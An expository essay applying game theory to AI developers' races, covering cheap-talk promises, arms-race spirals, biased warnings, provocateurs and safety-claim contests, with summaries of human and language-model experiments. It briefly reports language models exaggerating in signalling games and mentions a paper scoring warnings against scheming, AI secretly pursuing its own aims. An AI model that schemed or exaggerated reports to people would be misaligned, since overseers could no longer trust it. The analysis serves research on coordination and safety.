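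The tests disagree because they make different assumptions about when the speaker chooses its action. Joseph Farrell made this point in 1988, according to *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000). If a developer chooses its speed before deciding what to say, Aumann's argument is compelling, since the promise cannot affect a choice it has already made. If it speaks first, the promise may change its own best choice. Once it thinks its rival is at least 60 percent likely to respond by being Careful, it should be Careful too.

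The effect on the listener depends on how many insincere developers would make the same promise. Suppose the listener starts out thinking that its rival is 50 percent likely to be Careful, that every sincere developer promises, and that a fraction r of the insincere ones do too. After hearing a promise, it should put the probability at

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5r) = 1/(1 + r).

This probability reaches the 60 percent threshold if r is at most two thirds. Aumann's argument implies that r is 1, so the listener's estimate stays at 50 percent and the listener chooses Fast. But if a third of insincere developers would refuse to lie, r is two thirds, and the promise is enough to make the listener choose Careful.

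A company that bought its chips and fixed its training schedule before its chief executive called for restraint is close to Aumann's case, while one whose plans are still open when it speaks is closer to Farrell's. Both can make the same public promise to slow down, and a rival usually cannot tell which kind of company it is facing.

In Farrell and Rabin's business version of the problem, one of two competing firms tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If the firms compete repeatedly, restraint by both can be an equilibrium, so the proposal is self-committing. It is not self-signalling, because a firm that intends to cheat also wants its competitor to cut back. Farrell and Rabin still suspect that such talk often works, and note that antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices.

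Talking for longer does not necessarily lead players to coordinate. Heller and Kuzmics study players who can keep renegotiating as long as both stand to gain. They find that these players never fail to coordinate if the action they prefer to coordinate on is also the best choice against an opponent equally likely to do either. In stag hunts where it is not, as with Careful at p = 0.5, players can renegotiate and still fail to coordinate.

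### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) ran one of the first experiments on this kind of talk, in *Communication in Coordination Games*. In one game, players chose between a safe move, worth 800 points whatever the other player did, and a risky move, worth 1,000 if the other player also chose it and nothing otherwise. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, the two players never both chose the risky move when they could not send messages. They both chose it 53 percent of the time when one player could announce which move they intended to make, and 90 percent of the time when both could.

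These results do not settle the dispute, because players who intended to play safe got 800 whatever the other player did and had no reason to mislead anyone. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) therefore compared the game with a version in which the safe move paid 700 if both players chose it and 900 if the other player took the risk. In that version, a player who intended to play safe could gain 200 by falsely promising to take the risk, if the other player believed the promise.

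Clark and colleagues recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester, who played ten rounds, each against someone new. In half the sessions, both players first announced what they intended to choose. They promised the risky move about as often in the original game (86 percent of announcements) as in the new one (81 percent). When both promised it, both then chose it 137 of 148 times in the original game, but only 32 of 130 times in the new one.

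Talk did not raise earnings in the new game. Both players took the risk 18.5 percent of the time with talk, up from 5.5 percent without it. But the share of cases where only one player took the risk also rose, from 27 to 47 percent, and that player got nothing. These figures imply average earnings of about 638 points per round with talk and 649 without. In the original game, talk raised the average from about 684 to 886.

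In the running example at p = 0.5, the two developers' combined payoff is 50 whether one or both are Fast, but a mismatch shifts 15 from the developer that kept its promise to the one that broke it.

Charness found that talk worked much better. In the experiment, held in Barcelona, 252 people, mostly students, played ten rounds in changing pairs. In the sessions with messages, one member of each pair sent the other a written note announcing a move. Two players who took the risk got 90 each, two who played safe got 70 each, and a lone safe player got 80, so Aumann's argument applied. Senders promised the risky move 95 percent of the time, and after such a promise both players chose it in 282 of 315 cases. Varying a lone risk-taker's payoff between 50 and 0 made little difference.

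Charness also had some senders choose their move before writing the note, as in Aumann's argument. They still promised the risky move 82 percent of the time, but only 57 percent of those promises were true. Results varied widely between groups. In one group of six, players took the risk every time after a promise to do so, and in another, 3 times out of 46. These results did not differ significantly from play without notes under the strictest statistical test.

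| Experiment | Could a player gain by a false promise? | Who sent messages | Both took the risk, without messages | Both took the risk, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | No | One player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | No | Both players | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, original game | No | Both players | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, new game | Yes | Both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |
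| Charness, message before move | Yes | One player | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, move before message | Yes | One player | 13% | 38% |

Payoffs do not explain why Charness's results differ so much from those of Clark and colleagues. When Charness ran Clark and colleagues' new game with one sender, both players took the risk 84 percent of the time. Possible reasons for the difference are that notes on paper are more convincing than messages on a screen, that the two groups of students expected different things of each other, or that promises are harder to interpret when both players make them at once. The last reason is hard to reconcile with Cooper and colleagues' finding that two senders did better than one, although nobody in that game had a reason to lie.

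Theoretical results are also mixed on whether both sides should speak. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling (2009) model people who think only a few steps ahead about each other's reasoning. In simple symmetric games, messages from one player never make coordination on an equilibrium less likely, though they sometimes lower average payoffs. Messages from both players improve payoffs further in some games and do harm in others.

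Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, distinguishes two uses of talk. Players who want the same outcome but doubt each other need reassurance, which works best when both speak. Players who want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes need to settle on one. In experiments on this second problem, players coordinated 95 percent of the time when one spoke, 55 percent when both did and 41 percent when neither did. Farrell proved that talk cannot achieve complete coordination if preferences conflict even slightly in this way. AI developers could face this problem if they all wanted a pause but each wanted it to start while its own model was ahead.

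Even a promise that nobody has reason to fake may not be enough. Clark and colleagues tried a third game in which players who intended to play safe preferred their partner to play safe too, so a promise to take the risk was self-signalling. Players made that promise in only about half of their announcements, and most ended up playing safe. They could get 900 each by playing safe, and perhaps did not think 1,000 was worth the risk.

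### From students to companies

In theory, cheap talk should have no effect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, and it had almost none when Charness ran the game as an experiment. Senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time but kept only about one promise in ten, even though breaking a promise gained them just 20 to 40 US cents.

In many other experiments, people cooperated much more than this. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) examined 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that pure self-interest usually failed to explain the results. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 effect estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. A later meta-analysis,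 *Institutions and cooperation*, covered six decades of research and found that communication and sanctions were the features that increased cooperation most.

Farrell and Rabin suggest that people playing for moderate stakes may value mutual cooperation for its own sake, which would make the game a stag hunt in practice. Suppose that going Fast after promising to be Careful lowers a developer's payoff by g, through guilt, lower staff morale or a worse reputation. At p = 0.2, a developer facing a Careful rival gets 64 − g if it breaks its promise and 50 if it keeps it, so it does better to keep its word if g is more than 14. If g is more than 24, it does better to keep its word even against a Fast rival, because it gets 16 by being Careful and only 40 − g by going Fast.

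In a laboratory, g has to outweigh a few cents or dollars, but in the running example it has to outweigh 14, which is more than a quarter of what a company would earn if both developers were Careful. The company's managers also answer to investors, who may not share their discomfort about breaking a promise. Public statements resemble written messages more than face-to-face discussion, so the smaller of Balliet's two estimates is the better guide, though it too comes from experiments with much lower stakes.

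Companies have coordinated with very little talk when it was profitable. Heller and Kuzmics cite US auctions of radio spectrum in 1997, in which bidders used the last digits of their bids to show which regions they wanted, and so avoided competing for them. The case shows that firms can understand and act on messages with nothing to back them up. But the bidders could see each other's bids, whereas developers cannot easily see how fast their rivals are working. The bidders also needed to settle who would get what, and had less need to trust each other than developers do.

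### Language models that exchange messages

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested whether messages reduce conflict between language models. Two copies of a model repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. The payoffs were ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the models did not know that the game would last at most ten periods. Chupilkin ran 80 games without messages and 80 with them, using GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. An attack ended 52 of the games without messages and 34 with them.

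This is weak evidence that the models believed each other's promises. Almost all the attacks came in the first period, 51 of the 52 without messages and 33 of the 34 with them, and the models chose their first move before they could read each other's messages. The difference must therefore come mostly from the prospect of exchanging messages or from the different instructions. One-sided attacks also did not become rarer. There were 25 without messages and 27 with them, while games in which both models attacked at once fell from 27 to 7.

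The models also used the channel differently. In some games, GPT-5 proposed that each side give one round's notice before attacking. In another, it announced that it was attacking because attack was the dominant strategy. Claude Sonnet did not attack in any of these games, with or without messages.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied conversations between people and a language model. They had 180 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2 and another 54 play against each other. Each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, which made lasting cooperation one of the possible equilibria, so talk could help players settle on it, as in a stag hunt.

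People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 percent of rounds without chat, 84 percent after a single chat at the start of each game, and 85 percent when they could chat before every round. GPT-5.2 cooperated in at least 98 percent of first rounds even without chat, so chatting mainly changed what the people did. They almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. So one conversation can be enough when the partner nearly always starts by cooperating and rarely defects first, but competing developers have less reason to expect that of each other.

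### Five developers instead of two

The running example can include more developers if each Fast one still wins four times the market share of each Careful one. With five developers, each gets 20 if all are Careful. A lone Fast developer takes half the market and expects 50(1 − p), so Careful is the best response to four Careful rivals only if p is at least 0.6. For n developers, the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt is

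p = 0.75(1 − 1/n),

which gives 0.375 for two developers and approaches 0.75 as the number grows.

At p = 0.5, two developers are therefore in a stag hunt, but five are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a lone Fast developer would get 25 instead of 20. A promise to be careful might change the choice of a single rival, but with five developers it has no effect, even if four of them make it and the fifth believes them.

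Promises can matter when the hazard is higher, but with several rivals they have to be much more convincing. At p = 0.8, a developer with one rival does best to be Careful if it thinks the rival is at least 15 percent likely to be Careful. With four rivals that decide independently, it has to think each is at least about 74 percent likely to be Careful. Fast is the best response if any rival is Fast, so one refusal is enough to make the other promises irrelevant to the developer's choice. If a developer is 90 percent sure of each of four promises, the chance that all four rivals keep them is only 66 percent.

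In experiments, larger groups have more trouble coordinating when they can't communicate. Charness cites research in which small groups settled on the best equilibrium and large ones did not. In Chupilkin's games without messages, adding a third model raised the share of games that ended in an attack from 65 to 81 percent. Chupilkin did not test whether messages would have helped the three models.

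Balliet found that communication increases cooperation more in larger groups than in smaller ones, so talk may help most where coordination is hardest. Charness describes a stag hunt experiment with many players in which coordination improved as a larger fraction of them spoke. If that holds for companies, a joint statement by all five developers should do more than an appeal by one of them, as long as they believe the hazard is large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

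## Promises and warnings from a rival with private information

The developers in these examples knew each other's payoffs and were unsure only about what the other would do. When each also has private information, a developer can learn about its rival's intentions from a promise to be careful, and about the danger from a warning.

Even slight doubt about what a rival wants can change a developer's choice. In the running example at p = 0.5, Fast yields 10 less than Careful against a Careful rival and 15 more against a Fast one. Suppose some developers also get a private benefit from speed, perhaps because a founder is determined to finish first. If the benefit is more than 10, Fast is dominant. If it is 9, the developer chooses Careful when it is sure its rival will too, but chooses Fast if it thinks the rival is more than 4 percent likely to choose Fast.

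### How a few committed racers can alarm everyone

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models how this kind of doubt spreads between countries, rather than AI companies, and how communication affects it. Two countries decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Arming costs a country c, which only that country knows. If only one country arms, it gains m from its advantage and the other loses d.

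| | Rival arms | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −c | m − c |
| Hold back | −d | 0 |

Against a rival that holds back, arming is better if c is below m. Against a rival that arms, it is better if c is below d. When m is below d, there are therefore three kinds of country:

- If c is below m, the country arms whatever its rival does. It is a committed racer.
- If c is between m and d, it does whatever it expects its rival to do.
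- If c is above d, it never arms.

The 2004 paper leaves out the third kind by assuming that c is always below d. Two countries of the second kind are in a stag hunt, and both would prefer that neither armed. The trouble is that neither can be sure the other is not a committed racer. A country that thinks its rival will arm with probability x should arm if

c < (1 − x)m + xd.

To see how the fear spreads, suppose that m = 4, d = 100, and every cost between 0 and 80 is equally likely. Only the 5 percent of countries with costs below 4 are committed racers. But a country that expects them to arm should also arm if its cost is below 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 100 = 8.8, and 11 percent of countries have costs that low. An 11 percent chance of facing an armed rival raises the limit to about 14.6, and 18 percent of countries have costs below that. Repeating the calculation raises the share to 27, 37, 50,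 65 and 82 percent, and then to 100 percent.

Both countries reason this way before either has built anything. Both end up arming, although in 90 percent of pairs neither is a committed racer.

Let F(c) be the proportion of countries with costs below c. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if F(c)d is at least c at every possible cost, which they call the multiplier condition, then universal arming is the only equilibrium for any m above zero. The condition fails if too few countries are close to being committed racers. If 5 percent were committed and nearly all the others had costs between 50 and 80, even the most easily frightened of those others would arm only if it thought its rival was at least 48 percent likely to arm, so the committed 5 percent would not frighten them into arming.

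The spiral also requires each country to be unsure of the other's cost. If everyone knows one country's cost, and it is not too low, there is an equilibrium in which both countries almost always hold back when m is small. A developer whose motives are easy for outsiders to understand could therefore calm a race without promising anything.

### Which countries say what

Talk seems unlikely to help, because every country wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself. Aumann raised this objection to promises in a stag hunt. For a similar reason, countries can't be relied on to say truthfully whether they are aggressive or peaceful. An aggressive country would rather claim to be peaceful, because admitting its aggression would give its rival a reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if the multiplier condition holds and a single cutoff cost separates the countries that say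 they are aggressive from those that say they are peaceful, both countries arm for certain.

They found an equilibrium with a less obvious division. Before choosing, both countries announce either "Dove" or "Hawk" at the same moment.

| Kind of country | Cost of arming | Message | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough, including all committed racers | Lowest | Dove | Arms |
| Fairly tough | Intermediate | Hawk | Holds back if its rival also said Hawk, otherwise arms |
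| Normal | Highest | Dove | Holds back if its rival also said Dove, otherwise arms |

Very tough countries say Dove because they want an unarmed rival, and most rivals are normal countries that don't arm when both sides say Dove. Normal countries say Dove because saying Hawk would draw them into more arms races, which they find expensive. Fairly tough countries care most about matching what their rival does. They say Hawk because it lets them predict the rival's choice, even though they give up the chance to take advantage of a normal country. If both sides say Hawk, they trust each other enough not to arm, because countries committed to racing never say Hawk. If only one side says Hawk, both arm.

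The fairly tough countries set themselves apart by saying Hawk, which also lets normal countries trust each other. In the numerical example, these fairly tough countries have costs between about 15 and 29. A country with a cost just above 29 holds back if it thinks its rival is less than about 26 percent likely to arm. If every country with a lower cost armed, the chance would be 36 percent, and this country would arm too. But a rival that says Dove can't be fairly tough, so when both countries say Dove, the chance that the rival arms is only 23 percent. The country therefore holds back, and so do those with higher costs.

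The following percentages come from solving the equilibrium conditions for this example and for two smaller values of m. Without talk, every country arms in all three cases.

| Committed racers | Say Dove but arm | Say Hawk | Say Dove and mean it | Pairs in which neither arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (m = 4) | 19% | 17% | 64% | 44% |
| 1% (m = 0.8) | 14% | 6% | 80% | 65% |
| 0.1% (m = 0.08) | 6% | 2% | 93% | 86% |

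Baliga and Sjöström's main theorem is that the probability of restraint approaches 1 as m approaches 0. In this example, it rises slowly. Even when only one country in a thousand is a committed racer, at least one country arms in 14 percent of pairs. This equilibrium doesn't exist if more than about 7.6 percent of countries are committed racers.

Talk makes every kind of country better off on average, but a normal country can still end up unarmed against an armed rival. If 5 percent of countries are committed racers, the chance of this is 23 percent even after the two countries have exchanged "Dove" messages. Baliga and Sjöström show that in any equilibrium in which talk prevents arms races, committed racers must sometimes be able to arm against a peaceful rival, because they would never reveal what they are.

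They find examples of all three strategies in history. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, intending Britain to build more warships only if Germany refused, which it did. Hitler signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not mean to keep. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later held successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate the strategies but don't test the model. The model also has babbling equilibria and a second informative equilibrium, in which countries hold back only about half the time when m is very small.

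### Would this work for AI developers?

Baliga and Sjöström say that their argument applies to any coordination game in which players' types are private and independent. It applies to AI developers only if committed racers are rare. If most developers are committed racers, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where talk is no use.

Writers on AI disagree about whether this condition holds. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side values its own capability and dislikes its opponent's. A side that pauses alone therefore loses security at once, while the danger from unsafe AI lies in the future. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence would be so dangerous that it is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Both papers concern rival states or economies. A company may give less weight to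 a worldwide disaster than a government would, so the stag hunt is a less safe assumption for companies.

It is also doubtful that developers' reasons for speed are independent. Developers read the same research, depend on some of the same investors and face the same hazard, so one company's reasons are evidence about another's. Baliga and Sjöström expect that the arms race without talk would still occur under some shared influences, provided that the players differ enough. They don't show that the peaceful equilibrium with talk would still exist under those conditions.

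The two countries speak only to each other, but customers, staff and regulators also hear what a developer says. A fairly tough developer might prefer to say "we will race unless everyone stops", the closest equivalent to Hawk, but could lose customers or invite regulation by saying so. If it says something reassuring instead, rivals can no longer rule out that a careful-sounding developer is fairly tough, and the fear can start to spread again.

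### An outsider who wants a race

Messages from a third party can have the opposite effect. Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, add an outsider who knows how inclined country A is to arm and makes a public statement before A and its rival, B, choose. Everyone knows that the outsider is a provocateur who wants A to arm and B to hold back. The statement is still cheap talk. This version of the game also includes countries that never arm.

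The provocateur makes an inflammatory statement only when it will change what A does, which happens when A is a "weak moderate" in the paper's terms, a country that would hold back if left alone but arms if it expects B to arm. B infers from the statement that A is about to arm, so B arms too unless it is a country that never does. A expects this reaction and arms. The statement starts a race between countries that might have left each other alone, even though both know what the provocateur wants.

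The provocateur's silence also does harm, because B learns from it that A is not a weak moderate. Weak moderates would have held back in the absence of a provocateur, so ruling them out gives B more reason to worry about A. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the important clue is that a dog did not bark.

Suppose that m = 20, d = 60 and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Without an outsider, each country arms with a probability of 33 percent. A provocateur makes the inflammatory statement when A's cost is between 34 and 44, which happens about 10 percent of the time. A then arms for certain, and B arms with a probability of 60 percent. When the provocateur is silent, B still arms with a probability of 35 percent. Overall, the provocateur lowers the chance that neither country arms from 44 to 36 percent. The paper proves that the provocateur makes every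 type of both countries worse off, including those most eager to arm.

An outsider who wants peace can't undo the damage in this game. They would make a calming statement whatever A was like, so the statement would reveal nothing about A. The countries can't simply agree to ignore a provocation either, because Aumann's objection also applies to a proposal to stay calm. A leader who does not respond may also look weak at home.

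These results hold when one side's arming makes the other more eager to arm. This is true of the running example, where the advantage of Fast over Careful is greater against a Fast rival whenever p is above 0. An investor or politician with inside knowledge of one developer could therefore act as the provocateur by announcing that the developer was about to speed up. In Han and colleagues' race with a 50 percent chance of detection, by contrast, each developer did best by playing the opposite of its rival. Baliga and Sjöström find that in such games only a pacifist's message has any effect, and it makes one side back down while the other becomes more aggressive. A commentator who knows no more about the developers than they know about each other has less influence than the provocateur, whose effect depends on revealing something about A.

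### Warnings from a developer that gains if they are believed

Developers may also have private information about the hazard. Suppose one runs a test, finds that the next generation of models is more dangerous than people thought, and tells its rival. If the rival slows down, both are safer, but the developer that gave the warning also gains market share. The rival therefore has reason to suspect it of exaggerating, as critics accused AI companies of doing in 2026.

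The standard model of this problem is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which is about an informed sender and an uninformed receiver in general. In its best-known version, the sender observes a number θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let θ be the severity of the danger. The receiver then chooses a level of caution a, and would like it to equal θ. The sender would like it to equal θ + b, where b is the sender's bias. Their payoffs are:

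Receiver: −(a − θ)²

Sender: −(a − θ − b)²

The sender can't report θ exactly and be believed. If b is 0.1 and the receiver took every report at face value, a sender that had observed 0.4 would report 0.5. The receiver would learn to expect this and stop believing the reports. A vaguer message that tells the receiver only which range θ is in can still be believed.

Suppose there are two messages, "low" if θ is below some boundary t and "high" if it is above. On hearing "low", the receiver chooses the middle of the lower range, t/2. On hearing "high", it chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + t)/2. A sender that observes exactly t must be indifferent between the two, so its preferred level of caution, t + b, has to lie halfway between them:

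t + b = ½[t/2 + (1 + t)/2], so t = ½ − 2b.

At b = 0.1 the boundary is 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender that observes 0.29 wants the receiver to choose 0.39, which is slightly closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says "low". A sender that observes 0.31 wants 0.41, which is slightly closer to 0.65, so it says "high". Neither gains by lying. The first would like to exaggerate a little, but saying "high" would raise the receiver's choice too far.

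As the bias b grows, the cutoff t shrinks, reaching 0 when b is 0.25. At that bias or above, the sender would always say "high", so the receiver ignores the message. If the bias is small enough, the sender can credibly use more than two messages. Each message then covers a range 4b longer than the one below it (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, *Truthful AI Advisors*, 2026), which limits how many ranges fit between 0 and 1.

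| Bias b | Most messages that can survive | Boundaries between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None |

The range of dangers that share a single message is always widest at the top of the scale. At b = 0.1, a developer that finds a danger of 0.35 sends the same message as one that finds a danger of 0.95, and the rival responds to both with a caution of 0.65. Warnings are therefore least precise when the danger is greatest, and a developer with alarming evidence can't use its message to distinguish itself from one with much weaker evidence.

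The suspicion harms the sender too. With two messages at b = 0.1, the receiver's expected payoff is −0.031, compared with −0.083 if it learned nothing and 0 if it learned everything. The sender's expected payoff is always b² lower, so it gets −0.041 here but would get −0.01 if it could report θ exactly and be believed. A developer that expects to give warnings would therefore benefit from evidence its rival could check.

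Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the original proof that equilibria of this form exist, though the theorem itself was right. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found that a small chance that messages get garbled can improve communication at almost every bias below 0.5. A receiver that hears "low" then allows for a possible error and is a little more cautious. That brings its choice closer to what the sender wants, so the sender is less tempted to exaggerate. At b = 0.1, an error rate of 1 in 126 makes three messages possible and slightly improves both sides' expected payoffs.

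This theory applies to AI developers only if the sender wants a limited amount of extra caution from its rival. But in the running example, a developer always prefers a Careful rival, so it would give whichever warning was most likely to slow the rival down, and the rival would learn nothing. A real developer might want less alarm when the danger is low, for example because a frightened public would stop buying from the whole industry. Crawford and Sobel also assume that the receiver knows the size of the bias and that only the receiver acts. Rival developers can only guess at each other's bias, and both of them act, so a rival can watch whether a developer that gives a warning slows down itself.

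Senders in experiments reveal more than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in this game, told them θ, their bias b and their payoffs, and collected 39,569 messages. On a scale from 0 (messages carry no information about θ) to 1 (messages fully reveal θ), the models averaged 0.82 at b = 0.12, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. The average excludes one model that often ignored the required format. The models typically reported θ plus their bias, and telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

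When told how many ranges there should be, the reasoning models reported a correct equilibrium range in 20 to 99 percent of messages, so inability doesn't fully explain why they revealed so much without that information. The other models almost never reported a correct range even when told the number, so they may have revealed so much because the problem was too hard for them. According to the paper's review of earlier experiments, people also tend to reveal more than the equilibrium predicts, though they reveal less as their interests diverge from the receiver's.

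Exaggeration by a constant amount did no harm in the experiment because the receiver was a statistical procedure that had learned from the data how the models' reports related to θ, and so could subtract the bias. A developer that hears one warning from a competitor has no such record, so it should take little comfort from this result.

### Evidence from a private alarm

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, describes two competing AI labs, each with a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

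In the model, labs first fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. They fear losing their place in the race, so they require too high a level of risk before they will act, and even compelling warnings fail to bring about coordinated action on safety. The second result is that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing it selectively to make a warning look more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. The paper also proposes a simplified way to score early warnings, based on a published safety case for scheming (an AI system secretly pursuing its own aims).

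Selective reporting can make a warning much less informative. Suppose that a test raises an alarm 50 percent of the time if a model is dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it is safe, and that a rival initially thinks the model is 20 percent likely to be dangerous. If the developer runs one test and reports an alarm, the rival should raise its estimate to 56 percent. But if the developer runs ten independent tests and reports only that one of them raised an alarm, the estimate should rise only to 28 percent, because ten tests would produce at least one false alarm for 65 percent of safe models. A rival that doesn't know how many tests were run can't tell which estimate is right, so it has the same doubt about an honest developer that ran only one.

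A lab's warning would be easier to believe if its rival could soon run the same tests, because an exaggeration would quickly be exposed and the rival would have less reason to expect one. A warning given shortly before then can still lead both labs to act sooner. When one lab is far ahead, its rivals may be years from seeing the danger for themselves, so its warnings are hardest to believe, even if it is the only lab able to give them.

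### Warnings that advertise the prize

A rival may believe a warning completely and still speed up. Claims that AI will soon be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe also suggest that it will be powerful enough to make its owner very rich. In the running example, a lone Fast developer takes 80 of the market's 100, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 0.375. If a warning persuades both developers that the winner would take 90, the boundary moves to the point where

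90(1 − p) = 50, so p = 0.444.

At p = 0.4, for instance, a developer facing a Careful rival used to expect 48 from going Fast and 50 from being Careful. It now expects 54 from going Fast, so Careful is no longer a best response to anything the rival does, and it is no longer an equilibrium for both developers to be Careful.

The warning presumably also raises their estimate of p, which has the opposite effect. If the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.43, the game still changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma, because 0.43 is below the new boundary. If it rises to 0.5, the game remains a stag hunt.

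Even when the game stays a stag hunt, a developer can need more confidence in its rival before it chooses Careful. At p = 0.5 and with the earlier payoffs, it would choose Careful if it thought its rival was at least 60 percent likely to do the same. When the winner takes 90 and a lone Careful developer gets 10, that threshold rises to 80 percent. The warning would have to raise p from 0.5 to about 0.57 to bring the threshold back to 60 percent.

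These figures assume that each developer loses only its share of the market in a disaster. If the warning also convinces them that a disaster would do each of them at least 17 in further damage, the boundary falls back to 0.375 or lower, even though the winner takes 90. A statement that emphasizes what the first developer to build the technology would gain is therefore more likely to set off a race than one that emphasizes how a failure would hurt the company that caused it.

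News about who is ahead can also be dangerous. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a developer that has fallen behind may release an unsafe system early if it learns that its rival is about to reach the point where deploying AGI becomes worthwhile, because it expects to lose everything by waiting. Reliable information about each other's progress can therefore stabilize the race while both are far from that point, but prompt an early release when one gets close. The paper recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize, so that the trailing developer has less to lose by holding back.

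## Competing with safety claims for customers, investors and staff

A warning meant for rivals also reaches customers, investors and staff, who may prefer a company they think is careful. Safety claims can therefore win business, and each developer has to decide how many to make. An unsupported claim is easy to make, but reaching a large audience with it takes advertising, published research and executives' time.

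### A contest in claims

The following illustration again uses a market worth 100, but leaves out speed and disasters. Two developers divide the market in proportion to how much safety messaging each puts out. One sends m units, its rival sends r, and each unit costs the first developer k. Its payoff is

100m/(m + r) − km.

A little more messaging adds to its revenue at a rate of 100r/(m + r)² per unit, so it should keep going until that equals k. Solving for m gives its best response:

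m = √(100r/k) − r, or 0 if r is above 100/k.

If both developers have the same cost, they send the same amount in equilibrium. Putting r = m gives 2m = √(100m/k), so m = 25/k. Each developer then spends 25 and keeps 25. Each would keep 50 if both stayed silent, but that is not an equilibrium, because either developer could then win the whole market with one advertisement.

When claims cost less per unit, developers make more of them but save no money. If k falls from 5 to 1, each developer sends 25 units instead of 5, still spends 25 and still gets half the market. Spending depends on how much of the market the claims can influence. If they influence only 20 of the 100, each developer spends 5. Spending also depends on the number of competitors. Five developers with equal costs each spend 16 out of a revenue of 20, so together they spend 80 percent of the market's value.

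Safety messaging may cost a safer developer less than a careless one. A developer that already runs thorough tests can publish the results cheaply, while a careless one has to run the tests first or pay people to write claims that hide the gaps in its testing. A company that exaggerates may also have to pay more to keep its staff, who can compare its claims with what they see at work.

Suppose a unit costs the safer developer 2 and the other developer 8. The safer developer's best response to 2 units is √(100 × 2/2) − 2 = 8, and the other's best response to 8 units is √(100 × 8/8) − 8 = 2. Each developer is responding best to the other, so this is the equilibrium, and the safer developer takes 80 percent of the market.

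| Cost per unit (safer, less safe) | Units sent | Market shares | Each spends | Each keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 50 and 50 | 25 | 25 and 25 |
| 4 and 6 | 6 and 4 | 60 and 40 | 24 | 36 and 16 |
| 2 and 8 | 8 and 2 | 80 and 20 | 16 | 64 and 4 |

When safety claims cost both developers the same, both make the same number of claims however safe they are, so a customer who counts the claims learns nothing about safety. When claims cost the safer developer less, it makes more of them. But it does better than it would if both stayed silent only if claims cost its rival more than about 2.4 times as much. At costs of 4 and 6, the safer developer wins the larger share but ends up with 36, compared with 50 if both had stayed silent.

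### Answering talk with more talk, or with less

A developer's best response rises with its rival's messaging until the rival sends 25/k units, when both send the same amount, and falls after that. So if the rival increases its messaging, a developer that is sending more than the rival will also increase its own, while one that is sending less will cut back, because each further unit wins it less.

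In the example with costs of 2 and 8, if the less safe developer goes from 2 units of messaging to 3, the safer one's best response rises from 8 to about 9.2. If the safer developer goes from 8 units to 9, the other's best response falls from 2 to about 1.6, and it reaches zero when the safer developer produces 12.5. Developers with equal costs start at the peak of their best-response curves, so each responds to any change in the other's messaging by saying slightly less.

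This makes it valuable to commit to a budget first. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that a favourite who can commit in advance chooses more effort than in the ordinary equilibrium, and an underdog chooses less. Here, the safer developer would commit to 12.5 units, its rival would send nothing, and the safer developer would end up with 75 instead of 64. If the less safe developer could commit first, it would send only about 0.8 units. The safer one would then cut back to about 5.5, and both would be better off: the safer developer would get 76.6 instead of 64, and the less safe one 6.25 instead of 4. Dixit also found that when there are many contestants and no odds-on favourite, any one of them that could commit first would choose more effort than in the ordinary equilibrium. Several developers with similar reputations are closer to this case.

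### Claims that only a careful developer would make

Customers in this contest respond to the amount of messaging without considering what they can infer from it. If they knew that costs were equal, they would have no reason to listen, and neither developer would have a reason to spend money on messaging. A theory of informative claims has to explain why customers believe the claims.

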